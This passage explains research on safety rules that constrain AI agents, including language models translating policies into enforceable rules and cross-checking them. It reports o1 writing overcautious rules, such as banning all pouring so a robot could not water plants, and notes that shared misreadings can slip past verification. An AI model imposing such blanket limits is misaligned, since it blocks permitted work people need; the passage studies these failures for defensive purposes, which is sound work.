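People can write the rules by hand, and one rule sometimes prevents many hazards. In Wang and colleagues' household test of AgentSpec, one rule prevented 96 hazardous scenarios by stopping the robot from pouring liquid onto anything except a short list of suitable objects, such as houseplants. But companies' instructions can run to hundreds of lines, and they change, so researchers increasingly use language models to translate them into rules, which they call autoformalisation.

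Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to write AgentSpec rules from a description of the agent, a few example rules and, for two of the three kinds of agent, a tenth of the risky cases. The rules o1 wrote caught 87% of the risky programs in the remaining cases. For self-driving cars, which had no example cases, the rules prevented five of eight traffic violations. For household robots, the researchers report 95.6% precision, so few of the alarms were false, and 71% recall, so the rules missed 29% of the unsafe cases. Elsewhere they describe 95.6% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which can't be right if recall was 71%.

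The mistakes went in both directions:

- Given a vague instruction not to pour liquids in ways that cause harm, o1 banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water plants.
- Its rules about sensitive files protected the files named in the examples but not similar ones.
- A rule against heating unsuitable objects failed to recognise a kettle full of wine.
- A rule against collisions made the car brake suddenly for anything within five metres. The hand-written rule adjusted the car's following distance instead.

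Palumbo and colleagues recommend two checks on a translation. Coverage means every relevant requirement in the document has at least one formal rule, and faithfulness means every formal rule has support in the document. A translation can pass one check and fail the other. The ban on pouring, for example, covers its requirement but forbids much more than the requirement does.

MENTOR's translation process also tests what the rules do. One model translates the manual, and another reads the manual separately and writes sample runs, marking each as compliant or not. An ordinary program then applies the translated rules to these runs and lists every disagreement. For each one, the translator can correct its rules or dispute the label, and a third model settles any remaining disagreements. The process ends when the rules and the labels agree, or after a fixed number of rounds.

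Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 for this and found that compliance dropped with weaker models. They acknowledge that agreement between the rules and the sample runs doesn't prove the translation correct. If both models misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, the program finds no disagreement and the shield enforces the misreading.
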